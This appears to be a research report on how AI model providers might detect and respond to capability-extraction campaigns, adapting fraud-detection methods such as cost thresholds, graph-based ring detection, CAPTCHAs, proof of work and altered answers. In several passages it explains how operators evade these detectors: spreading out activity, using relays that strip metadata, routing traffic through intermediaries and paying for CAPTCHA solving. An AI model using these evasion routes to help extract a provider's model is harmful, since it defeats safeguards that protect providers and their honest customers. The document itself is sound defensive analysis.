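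The more useful finding for extraction is that the model needed few labels. Ant's Hong Kong business had only 732 known frauds for training. After first training on unlabelled payments, the model caught 27.8% of the fraud at the same alert budget with a tenth of the labels, while the same design without that first step caught 10.4% with all of them. A model provider similarly has billions of unlabelled requests and few confirmed extractors, though it would still need some labels it can trust.

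### When a block is worth its mistakes

A score becomes useful once the firm decides how high it must be to justify a block. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the firm approves a fraud, and C the cost of blocking a genuine customer. Approving the payment costs p × L on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

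If wrongly refusing a customer costs $20 in annoyance and lost business, the firm should block the order for the $600 television when the probability of fraud exceeds 20/620, or about 3%. It should therefore block the order even if it is 96% likely to be genuine. For a $10 purchase, the threshold is 20/30, or about 67%. Elkan makes the same point about large card payments, and in his general formula only the relative size of the costs matters.

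For an API account, L is the harm that closing the account would prevent. Suppose L is $500 for one account in a large campaign, and wrongly closing a business customer's account costs $5,000. The provider should close the account only if it is at least 91% sure that the account belongs to the campaign. If wrongly closing a free account costs $20, the threshold is under 4%. These amounts are invented, and the real value of L is especially uncertain because nobody has measured how much a campaign's answers improve the rival's model. If the operator replaces a closed account within hours, L is little more than the cost of a new account, and the threshold rises.

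The formula also leaves out other parties' losses. A wrongly banned company may lose far more than the provider does, so a provider that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is extracting, and that a detector catches 90% of these accounts with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A provider with a million accounts has 100 extractors, and the detector flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest accounts. Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged accounts, or about 8%, are extracting.

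The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. No provider has published the true share, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed share of extractors | Extractors flagged per million accounts | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

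A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 0.05% for a filter that looks for dangerous content in single exchanges. Even at 0.1%, many blocks can be wrong when fraud is rare. Stripe wrote in 2023 that about 1 in 1,000 card payments is fraudulent and that its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, that is 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, only about half of its blocks would be correct.

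A shop can accept that because a wrong block costs it little. With the costs assumed above, an 8% chance of guilt would justify a closer look at either a free account or a business account, but would justify closing only the free one.

Scoring linked accounts together can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the million accounts form 50,000 groups of 20, each run by one person or company, and the 100 extracting accounts make up five of these groups. The provider acts only if the detector flags at least three accounts in a group. If false alarms on individual accounts are independent, about one honest group in 900,000 will reach that threshold, so the provider should expect to flag all five extracting groups and very probably no honest ones.

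But false alarms within a group are unlikely to be independent, because colleagues use the same software for similar tasks. If the accounts in one honest group out of every 10,000 set off the detector together, the provider flags five honest groups along with the five guilty ones. If all the false alarms come in whole groups, it flags 50 honest groups, and only 9% of the flagged groups are guilty, hardly better than before. A provider could estimate how often it flags honest groups by running the detector on groups it knows are honest, such as the staff accounts of companies it has verified.

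### Card testing

Thieves who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which cards still work. To find out, they run a program that attempts a very small payment with each card or saves it on a website as a payment method. They can then sell the working cards at a higher price. This is card testing, the form of payment fraud closest to an extraction campaign spread over many accounts. Each attempt is too small to matter and each card may appear only once, so the amount and the card's history reveal little, and the evidence is in what the attempts have in common.

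Stripe says it blocked more than 20 million card-testing attempts a day at the peak of a wave in 2022. Chargebacks were little help in training a detector, and the card networks supply no labels for card testing. Stripe therefore developed its own way to label these payments and trained a separate model on the results. It also added dozens of rate limits and cut the time to launch an updated model from a day or two to an hour. By its own account, these changes halved the number of attacks that got through and did not block more legitimate payments.

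Stripe later applied its own payment foundation model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, to the same problem. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the introduction to an interview with a Stripe executive, reports that the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement gives a 64% improvement for attacks on large businesses, which matches the relative increase between those two rates. These are the vendor's own figures, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Stripe also had to measure detection against its own labels, so any kind of attack that its labelling method missed would not be counted as undetected.

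The precedent is encouraging because it shows that a company can build a detector without complaints from victims. But card testers leave two signs that extractors don't. Many of their cards don't work, which produces an unusual number of declined payments, whereas nearly all of an extractor's requests can succeed. Card testers also often send thousands of attempts through one small shop, which may never have had so many customers. A large model provider handles so much traffic that an extraction campaign can run for weeks without noticeably changing the total.

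### Stolen cards and sign-ups at AI companies

An operator who pays for API accounts with stolen cards is committing ordinary card fraud, so payment scoring applies directly to this part of the problem. The API provider can buy the same scoring service as any online shop. Stripe names Anthropic as a customer in its marketing and says that the number of legitimate Anthropic payments wrongly blocked fell by 83%.

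Vendors have also extended scoring from payments to sign-ups. Lin and Wang's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* describes a system that uses the card, the device and the payment history across Stripe's other customers. It can check whether a card has already been used for other free trials and whether later charges succeeded. Stripe says it blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months and saved them an estimated $4.4 million, or about $8 per trial. It also claims 90% accuracy in predicting abuse. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if one trial in ten were abusive, a system that approved everyone would also be 90% accurate.

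Bakouch reports in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network have links to multi-account abuse. This figure includes people who open a second account to get another free trial, so it is not an estimate of extraction. It suggests that a provider looking for extractors among accounts with shared details will find many people who only wanted to save money.

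Bakouch also describes a score that predicts, as usage accumulates, whether a customer will fail to pay the bill. This would catch an extractor who planned to leave without paying. A well-funded laboratory can pay, so all its payment signals would look normal. An operator who uses hired helpers' real cards would also cause no chargebacks. Payment scoring therefore blocks the cheapest ways to obtain accounts but misses operators who can afford better ones.

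### Labels for extraction

Stripe's remedy of letting through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block would not give a model provider any labels, because no chargebacks would follow. The provider would have more prompts to examine, but extractors would also get more answers. To train and test a detector, the provider needs other evidence of which accounts were extracting.

The easiest labels to collect are the provider's own past bans, but they contain its past mistakes. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes a delivery firm with couriers who steal orders. The firm's risk system had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 warned couriers it never deactivated were also thieves. A detector trained on these decisions would learn from many thieves labelled as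 honest. It could score well against the old decisions while missing the same thieves. A provider can lessen the problem by treating accounts it never banned as unlabelled instead of honest.

Test purchases give much firmer labels because the provider knows where the traffic came from, as in Venugopalan and colleagues' experiment with bought bot traffic. The provider can buy access from a transfer station, send a prompt containing a long random string, and search its own logs for that string. The account that delivered the prompt belongs to the reseller's pool. Repeating the test reveals more of the pool. If a reseller spreads requests randomly over 500 accounts, 1,000 test prompts should reach about 430 of them.

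However, a test purchase proves only that an account resells access, not that anyone is training a model on the answers. Most of a reseller's customers may be ordinary programmers. Test purchases also label only the resellers willing to sell to a stranger. They would never identify a laboratory that runs its own accounts, so a detector trained on these labels might become very good at finding resellers but stay poor at finding such laboratories.

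Reports from partners can fill some of that gap. Another model developer may have seen the same payment details in a campaign it investigated, and a cloud platform may know that several customers share one owner. Such a report is valuable if the partner has evidence the provider lacks. If both companies flagged the account because of the same suspicious address, the partner's report adds almost nothing, so the provider needs to know why the partner flagged it.

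Traces in a rival's model come closest to proving that somebody used the answers for training. The model's output might identify it as Claude, or contain a rare mistake that only Claude makes. But a developer can also collect text written by Claude from the public web, which contains a great deal of it, without querying the API. The evidence also appears months after the requests, when the rival releases its model, and it points to a company without identifying the accounts. To narrow down the accounts, the provider could give different groups slightly different answers to the same unusual question and check which version the rival's model learned. Honest customers in those groups would get the altered answers too, so the differences would have to be harmless.

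None of these labels comes from a random sample of accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how common extraction is or what share of it a detector misses. To estimate either, a provider would have to select accounts at random, with known probabilities that are higher for suspicious accounts, and have people investigate each one. Weighting each result by one over the account's selection probability would then give an estimate for all accounts, as it does for payments. If only 1 account in 10,000 is extracting, a plain random sample of 10,000 would contain about one extractor and might well contain none. Oversampling suspicious accounts helps, but the estimate remains rough for campaigns that look entirely normal. Investigators can also be wrong, since an extractor with a plausible company and a paid bill may pass review. This is less of a problem for payments because cardholders usually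 know whether they made a purchase.

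## Finding rings of accounts in graphs

Scoring accounts in groups only helps if the provider knows which accounts belong together. Fraud teams work this out from details that accounts share. They call a set of accounts a ring if one operator runs them all and passes them off as independent. They search for rings in a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines.

### From shared details to a graph

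A graph for finding rings of accounts has every account on the left and, on the right, the details accounts can share, such as payment cards, IP addresses, devices, phone numbers and email domains. A line connects each account to each detail it has used. Two accounts are linked if their lines meet at the same detail.

Here is an invented example of six accounts, A to F, at a provider with a million customers:

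| Shared detail | Which of the six share it | Accounts with this detail in total |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | A and B | 2 |
| Phone number | B and C | 2 |
| Rare browser fingerprint | A and C | 5 |
| Office network address | C and D | 3,000 |
| Virtual card issuer | D and E | 40,000 |
| Public email domain | E and F | 250,000 |

If every shared detail counts as a link, all six accounts form one group. If only rare details count, A, B and C form a group and the other three stand alone. The second grouping is far more likely to be right. Even if C belongs to a ring whose members all use the office network, they are a handful among 3,000 accounts, so D's use of the network is weak evidence that D belongs to the ring. The group of A, B and C would also stay connected if any one of its three links turned out to be a mistake.

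Common details also produce far more links than rare ones. A detail shared by d accounts links d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the card number links one pair, the office network about 4.5 million and the virtual card issuer about 800 million. A provider that gave all links equal weight would mostly find accounts linked by coincidence.

Several weak signs that one operator runs a group of accounts can together be strong evidence, but only if the signs are independent. Colleagues at one company often share an office network, a card issuer and an email domain for the innocent reason that they work together. Accounts that share no details may still belong to one operator. For example, a virtual card issuer can give each account its own card number, so one operator can pay for a thousand accounts without repeating a card.

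### Accounts that act at the same time

Even if an operator buys separate cards and phone numbers, the accounts can reveal the ring by acting together. Facebook used this signal against sellers of fake "likes". *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines suspicious behaviour as at least n users liking the same m pages, with their likes on each page falling within one time window, which can differ from page to page. A looser version also counts users who match on most of the m pages.

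Finding such groups exactly takes too long on a large graph, so the program starts from individual likes and improves each guess by repeating two steps. It shifts the time windows to include more users, then swaps pages to include more of those users' likes.

The rule limits what a group can do together, however many accounts it has. If an operator with N accounts wants to like M pages at once, and simply uses as many accounts as possible on each page, the most likes it can place without triggering the rule is

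(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Under these settings, an operator with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages could place 5,824 likes at once instead of 100,000. After that, each page would be limited to fewer than 20 more likes a week.

Facebook staff examined 22 of the groups the method caught in February 2013, and all 22 had produced likes deceptively. Five consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 involved real people's accounts that were used to produce likes through malware, stolen passwords or trickery, including 13 groups that relied on malicious browser extensions. The method had correctly detected coordination, but most of the account owners were victims.

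*CopyCatch* relies on the fact that a user can like a page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe a successor called SynchroTrap that handles repeated actions, which makes it closer to what a model provider needs. It records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the address a login came from or the page a user liked. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of accounts i and j is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions, a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

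Sim(i, j) = |A_i ∩ A_j| / |A_i ∪ A_j|

SynchroTrap compares the actions that two accounts take over a period such as a week. Their similarity is the number of matching actions divided by the total number of actions, with each match counted once. If two accounts each log in ten times and eight of the logins match, the similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. With one match it would be 1/19, or about 0.05. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, and treats accounts that are linked directly or through other accounts as one cluster.

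In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security team checked random samples and confirmed that 99% to 100% of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the type of action. For each type, Facebook's other defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts. Nobody knows how many synchronised accounts SynchroTrap missed, since there was no complete list to compare with.

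Part of that precision came from discarding small clusters. Facebook acted only on clusters of more than 200 accounts, because its staff had found that nearly all accounts in those were malicious. Ordinary Facebook users seldom do the same things at the same times in groups that large, but API customers do. If 500 companies run the same document-processing software on its default schedule of midnight every night, their accounts will all send the same prompt template at that time, and their similarity could be close to 1.

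Operators can also spread their actions out. *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* found that Facebook's graph methods worked poorly against "like farms" whose accounts acted slowly and also liked popular pages. Cao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how many accounts could use one object without matching too closely, but for a week divided into one-hour windows, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to be reassuring. The true limit is probably much lower, but finding it is an unsolved mathematical problem. In practice, money limits operators, because spreading actions out means renting more addresses or delivering more slowly.

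The SynchroTrap paper gives two reasons why accounts in a ring act alike at about the same time. An operator has limited resources, so its accounts share machines and addresses. It must also finish a job by a deadline, so its accounts act on the same target. The first reason also applies to extraction, but the second applies much less. Someone who buys likes wants thousands of accounts to do the same thing to one page, whereas a laboratory wants thousands of different answers and gains little from asking the same question through every account. Its accounts may share a template or a subject, but the operator can vary both and still get the answers it wants.

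### Unusually dense blocks

Timing is unnecessary if the accounts share enough other details. A ring of 30 accounts that all use the same ten addresses creates 300 lines between just 40 points, and such a dense block is rare by chance. Earlier methods searched for dense blocks, but fraudsters could mislead them with camouflage, by adding lines to popular objects so that their accounts resembled everyone else's. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a score that camouflage can't lower. For a set S of accounts and objects, it is the average suspiciousness

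g(S) = f(S) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of points in the set, and f(S) is the total weight of the lines inside it, plus any prior suspicion about individual points. A line to an object that d accounts use has weight 1/log(d + 5), so lines to popular objects count for less.

The program starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the point whose lines add the least weight. It calculates g after every removal and returns the set with the highest g. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible set.

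The proof starts with the best set, where every point must contribute at least the average, because removing a point that contributed less would raise the average. Just before the program removes the first member of this set, that point still contributes at least the best average. The program always removes the weakest point, so every other remaining point contributes at least as much. Adding up these contributions counts each line twice, once for each end, so the average at that moment is at least half of the best.

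Camouflage fails because it only adds lines from the ring's accounts to objects outside the ring. The lines inside the block stay, and their weights depend only on how many accounts use the ring's own objects. Some invented cases, with natural logarithms and no prior suspicion, show what does change the score:

| Block | Lines inside | Weight per line | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ring accounts that all use the same 10 addresses | 300 | 0.281 | 2.11 |
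| The same ring, after also using 100 popular addresses | 300 | 0.281 | 2.11 |
| The same ring, when 30 honest accounts also use each of its addresses | 300 | 0.240 | 1.80 |
| The same ring, if each account uses only 2 of the 10 addresses | 60 | 0.417 | 0.63 |
| An office address with 3,000 accounts | 3,000 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| A company with 500 accounts that all use the same 20 addresses | 10,000 | 0.161 | 3.09 |

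The office address that caused trouble in the six-account example is now harmless. An operator can still lower the score by reusing its addresses less, but it then needs more addresses for the same number of accounts. The last row shows the main problem for a model provider. A large company whose staff all connect through the same gateways forms a denser block than the ring, so the program would return the company first. Hooi and colleagues note that fraud is hard to find if it is much less dense than the densest honest blocks. Before searching, a provider would have to remove the companies it has verified from the graph.

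The researchers tested the program on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of all possible follows existed. People who didn't know which accounts came from the block then reviewed a sample. They labelled 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of sampled accounts outside the block with similar follower counts. The block was clearly abnormal, but banning everyone in it could have removed many accounts that showed no other sign of fraud.

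### Communities of accounts and addresses

In *EvilCohort*, Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) looked for accounts controlled by botnets, using only a log of which account connected from which address. A botnet operator has a limited number of infected computers and accounts, and connects each account from many of the computers so that the operation survives if some of them disappear.

Their program leaves out accounts that used only a few addresses and links the rest, weighting each link by the number of addresses the two accounts share. It then searches for communities, which are groups with much more weight inside them than expected from their members' total number of links. It starts with each account in its own community, moves accounts to a neighbouring community whenever this improves the division, then merges each community into a single point and repeats.

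The researchers ran it on one day of traffic at a large webmail service, with 21.4 million active accounts. They already knew of 170,427 accounts that had mostly sent spam that day.

| Threshold for addresses per account | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts among them | Share of flagged accounts in communities judged innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 94,874 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 51,868 | 3.0% |
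| 10 | 25,490 | 16,626 | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 1,247 | 0% |

Flagging every account with ten or more addresses would have been wrong in 32% of cases, compared with 1.7% for flagging communities. But the 1.7% came from a lenient test, which counted a community as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers. At that threshold, about 65% of the flagged accounts were known spammers, and most of the rest were counted as malicious only because they shared a community with them. The innocent communities averaged nine accounts, and the malicious ones 370 or more. The researchers suspect that many of the small communities were households or offices whose internet provider kept changing their address.

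Honest customers of a model API would look much more like botnets. A company that runs its software in the cloud may start dozens of servers in the morning and shut them down at night, and the cloud provider may later give their addresses to another customer. After a few weeks, two unrelated companies could have used many of the same addresses. The API provider could reduce these false matches by counting a shared address only if both accounts used it within about an hour of each other.

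### Why trust between friends does not carry over

Social networks have also approached the problem from the other side, by starting with accounts they trust. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues presented in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), gives a fixed amount of trust to a few accounts that staff have verified. In each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

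T_new(v) = sum of T_old(u)/deg(u) over all friends u of v

Here deg(u) is the number of u's friends. If these steps continued long enough, trust would spread over the whole network in proportion to each account's number of friends. SybilRank stops early, after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. By then trust has spread widely among real users, but little has crossed the few friendships between real and fake accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the likely fakes at the bottom.

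On Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported.

The method assumes that fake accounts have few real friends. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf et al., 2015) objects that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks. SynchroTrap's designers found that some of the malicious accounts it caught were in the middle or even near the top of SybilRank's ranking.

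Model APIs pose a more basic difficulty because their customers have no links to one another comparable to friendships. A friendship is some evidence of trust, since a real person had to accept it. Shared cards and addresses can't replace friendships, because an operator can create as many of these links as it likes among its own accounts. An honest company with its own card and servers may share nothing with any other customer, so it would receive no trust and rank alongside the fakes. Suspicion could instead spread through the graph from banned accounts, but a shared card would then count as evidence that the same operator controls both accounts, rather than evidence that one customer vouches for another.

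### Models that learn from the graph

A graph neural network learns what a ring looks like from labelled examples, whereas all the methods so far depend on a person's idea of one. It starts with a list of numbers for each account, such as its age and volume, and repeatedly updates them by mixing in the neighbours' numbers. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two steps away. A classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the account is fraudulent.

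This mixing becomes a weakness when a fraudster has mostly honest neighbours. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on WeChat Pay, one of the largest payment platforms. Fraudsters there build up normal-looking payment histories and commit only a little fraud, at random times. By the paper's measure, they were 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% for fraudsters in a standard research dataset from Amazon. Averaging over neighbours then hides what little difference is left.

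Their model first shuffles users into random groups, which separates fraudsters from the honest contacts they have cultivated. It then learns from labelled cases what fraudsters have in common, generates artificial links between similar users, and uses both the original and artificial links to detect fraud. Across five datasets, it beat earlier models by up to 11% on one measure of ranking quality and up to 44% on another. The method needs cases labelled by experts, and model providers have few of them.

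Some recent tests on simulated data are useful mainly for how they measure success. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) planted a multi-account fraud pattern in simulated payments. A model that scored payments individually caught 30 of the 39 planted payments in the test data, and with graph features it caught all 39. Its recall on other frauds fell slightly, from 89.2% to 88.4%. But payments from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data, so the model may partly have recognised rings it had already seen. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026) avoids this by keeping each simulated ring entirely in one set. It also found that difficulty depends on a ring's shape. Detection held up at most sizes for rings that transfer loyalty points along a chain of accounts, but got sharply worse for large groups of fake hotel reviewers. A provider that tests only on the kind of ring it has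 already caught could therefore badly misjudge how well it would detect other kinds.

Delays also limit these systems. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) adds a ring detector to a payment model. The detector turns details of the device, such as its model, browser and screen resolution, into a code, and counts how many earlier payments with the same code turned out to be fraudulent. Its main limit was that most of a ring's activity took place before any bank had confirmed a fraud. A model provider would often wait longer for confirmation, because there is no cardholder to report extraction.

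### Links in the disclosed campaigns

Anthropic's February disclosure contains the best public evidence on whether extraction campaigns leave such links. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and coordinated their timing, which are the three signs that graph methods use. The shared payment methods alone would have linked many of the accounts.

Anthropic thought the coordination might be load balancing, in which software spreads requests over many accounts to get more through and attract less notice. SynchroTrap's success at catching this would depend on the time window. If the software gives each account a request in turn, all the accounts are active in every hour and match closely. If it runs one batch of accounts in the morning and another in the afternoon, accounts from different batches never match, although it is still a pattern if one batch starts whenever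 another stops.

An operator that uses several types of account, as Moonshot did, can break up the graph because each type leaves different details. A personal subscription has a card and a browser fingerprint, while the cloud company holds a cloud customer's payment details. An account from a programme for students or start-ups, which Anthropic lists among the most commonly exploited routes, may have no card. One person's accounts of different types can therefore share no detail that the provider can see.

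Anthropic eventually identified Moonshot through request metadata, the details that accompany a request besides the prompt, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Metadata also led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek. In a graph, a rare detail of this kind would link accounts as well as a shared payment card does, and it can connect accounts of different types. But Anthropic has now disclosed this method publicly, and a relay can remove or replace any metadata the request doesn't need.

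Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it has not described them or published their error rates. The disclosures show that some campaigns left strong links between accounts, but not how many accounts a graph method would have caught.

### Merging customers who have nothing to do with each other

Wrong links do more damage in a graph than in a list, because each link can connect to others. If a freelance programmer sets up accounts for a bank and for a grey-market reseller on the same laptop, a program that follows every link will put the bank in the reseller's ring. An accountant who pays several clients' bills with one card would link those clients in the same way.

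A standard result about random graphs shows how quickly false links can join unrelated accounts. If accounts have fewer than one false link each on average, the false links produce only small clusters. Above one, a single giant cluster appears, and at an average of two it contains about 80% of all accounts. Among a million accounts, two false matches per million pairs are enough to reach that average. In practice, false matches tend to concentrate in particular offices and universities instead of spreading evenly, so the threshold would be different. Even so, a matching rule that looks very accurate for one pair of accounts can be useless for a million accounts.

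Providers can reduce the risk by requiring two unrelated kinds of evidence for each link, such as a card and a rare fingerprint, and by letting old links expire, since phone numbers and addresses pass to new owners. They can also search for communities instead of following every chain, so that one stray link doesn't join two otherwise separate groups. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a payments case in which seven shell accounts passed money through a central account. The model flagged the ring but not two innocent accounts that had also dealt with the central one. It recovered 96.5% of rings overall, but that figure doesn't show how often it flagged innocent neighbours elsewhere, which a provider would need to know before banning whole clusters.

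### When the ring belongs to a reseller

Linking accounts works best against a laboratory that opens and runs its own, because the ring then belongs to the extractor. Many campaigns instead go through transfer stations, where the accounts belong to a reseller and its customers do not appear in the graph.

Suppose a reseller has 500 accounts and 1,000 customers, and sends each of its million daily requests through a randomly chosen account. One customer is a laboratory that is extracting the model's capabilities and buys 40% of the traffic. Each account then carries about 2,000 requests a day, of which about 800 come from the laboratory. This share hardly varies between accounts, so every account mixes the laboratory's requests with other customers'. A perfect graph method would find all 500 accounts but would still not separate the laboratory from the other 999 customers.

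Banning the whole cluster stops the laboratory until the reseller replaces the accounts, but it also cuts off the reseller's other customers. CNAS describes these customers as a broad mix of Chinese developers, researchers and others who can't buy the models directly. They may be breaking the provider's rules, but most are probably not training a rival model. The provider may still decide that it is entitled to ban them, but it should then record that it closed a reseller rather than that it caught 500 extraction accounts.

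Legal intermediaries, by contrast, leave no visible ring of accounts. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface. According to CNAS, such services can present their own credentials and network address, so a laboratory's requests look like any others from the same service. The provider sees one large, stable customer. The intermediary knows who sent each request but has no obligation to tell the provider. A laboratory could therefore switch from an obvious ring to a respectable business account within a day.

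Grouping requests instead of accounts can work better. Within the reseller's pool, a provider could group all prompts that share a template or a narrow subject, whichever accounts they came through. The laboratory's 400,000 daily requests might fall into a few large groups, while a programmer's 600 would form a small one. The provider could then act against the large groups and leave the rest of the pool alone. Facebook took a similar precaution with hijacked accounts that SynchroTrap detected. It cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster and kept the owner's genuine likes.

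Some of the large groups would belong to app developers with many users, so someone would still have to judge what each group is for. Grouping also depends on the extractor using its own prompts. It would probably fail in the relaying case that 林 describes from Anthropic's September report, because those prompts came from Kimi's ordinary customers and are unlikely to have shared a template or subject.

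## What defenders do once traffic looks suspicious

A provider that suspects an account can close it or take a milder step, such as requiring a test or a fee, withholding the most valuable part of each answer, altering the answers, or continuing to watch. These responses differ in how much they hinder an extractor, how much they burden an honest customer, and how much they reveal to the extractor, who can infer from any visible reaction that something made the account look suspicious.

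### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a small task that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus. For *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) had people solve more than 318,000 of them. Image puzzles took 9.8 seconds on average, and when three people got the same puzzle, all three gave the same answer only 71% of the time. The audio puzzles that blind users depend on took 28.4 seconds on average, and all three people agreed only 31% of the time.

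Programs have since overtaken people. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, timed 1,400 people and compared them with published results for automated solvers:

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: time | People: correct | Programs: time | Programs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
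| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their program solved every picture challenge it met.

Attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so they never had to wait for better programs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this market in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) and found services that charged about $1 per thousand solutions. In the mid-2020s, advertised prices were still around $1 to $3 per thousand. At $3, an operator who needs 24,000 accounts pays $72 to get past one CAPTCHA on each. If a million honest customers each spend 25 seconds on the same CAPTCHA, they lose almost 7,000 hours in total.

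A CAPTCHA at sign-up still stops the crudest scripts, and it is a mild response to a suspicious visitor, who can solve it and carry on. But a model API can't use one on the requests themselves, because a legitimate request may come from a company's nightly batch job, with no person there to solve it.

### Proof of work

Proof of work requires computing time from the client instead of human attention. The server sends a random string, and the client has to find a number that, combined with the string, produces a hash beginning with a set number of zeros. The only way to find one is to try numbers until one works. If the hash is written in base 16, each extra zero multiplies the average number of attempts by 16, but the server still needs only one calculation to check the result.

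Proof of work, which makes a sender solve a computational puzzle for each message, comes from the fight against junk email. A cost of a fraction of a cent per message might ruin a spammer and go unnoticed by everyone else. Laurie and Clayton (2004) tested the idea in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be if spammers solved them on hijacked computers. The two answers were similar, but when Laurie and Clayton checked them against a large internet provider's records, they found that puzzles this hard would have prevented a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual volume. Liu and Camp replied in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006) that the server could set easy puzzles for senders with a good record and hard ones for the rest. This works only if the server can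 already tell the two groups apart fairly well.

The debate returned in 2025 with Anubis, a free program that puts such a puzzle in front of a website. The programmer Xe Iaso wrote it after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's own code server, and many open-source projects adopted it. The default puzzle asked for four zeros, or 65,536 attempts on average, after which the visitor received a cookie that was valid for a week. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in August 2025 what this would cost a crawler. He counted 11,508 sites that used Anubis and assumed a computer that makes about 2.1 million attempts a second:

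11,508 × 65,536 / 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds

Six minutes of computing would therefore be enough to get a week's access to all of them. Site operators who defended Anubis replied that it had still cut their load, because many crawlers didn't run scripts or keep cookies and so never attempted the puzzle. If so, the program worked mainly by checking whether visitors used a browser, and that check loses its value once crawlers adapt. The code-hosting site Codeberg reported the same month that some crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

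Computational puzzles deter extraction through a model API less than they deter web crawling. Suppose each request requires a puzzle that takes ten seconds of computing, at an illustrative price of five cents an hour. That adds about $0.00014 per request, which might stop a crawler that copies billions of pages, each worth perhaps a hundredth of a cent to it. An extractor who pays 12.5 cents for a long answer would see the cost rise by only about 0.1%. To raise it by 10%, the puzzle would have to take 15 minutes, and every honest customer would have to solve it too. Raising the price of answers by 10% would have the same effect on the extractor without wasting electricity.

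### Decoy pages

In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads unwelcome crawlers into a maze of pages written by a language model. The links into the maze are invisible to people, so a visitor that follows them through four levels of pages is very unlikely to be a person. Cloudflare can then add that visitor's traits to its bot fingerprints. The maze also wastes the crawler's time on worthless text without affecting legitimate visitors, and the crawler receives no error message to reveal that it has been detected.

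Cloudflare's maze works because crawlers follow links. A model API has no links to follow, and the customer decides what to ask. Model providers could still adopt the practice of giving a suspect useless content instead of refusing. Cloudflare filled its pages with true but irrelevant facts to avoid spreading falsehoods. A model provider doesn't have this harmless option, because a customer who asks about a contract will notice at once if the answer is about something else.

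### Altered answers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than decoys and recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected extractors, so that the stolen data is worth less. Unlike a ban, this gives them no clear signal to react to.

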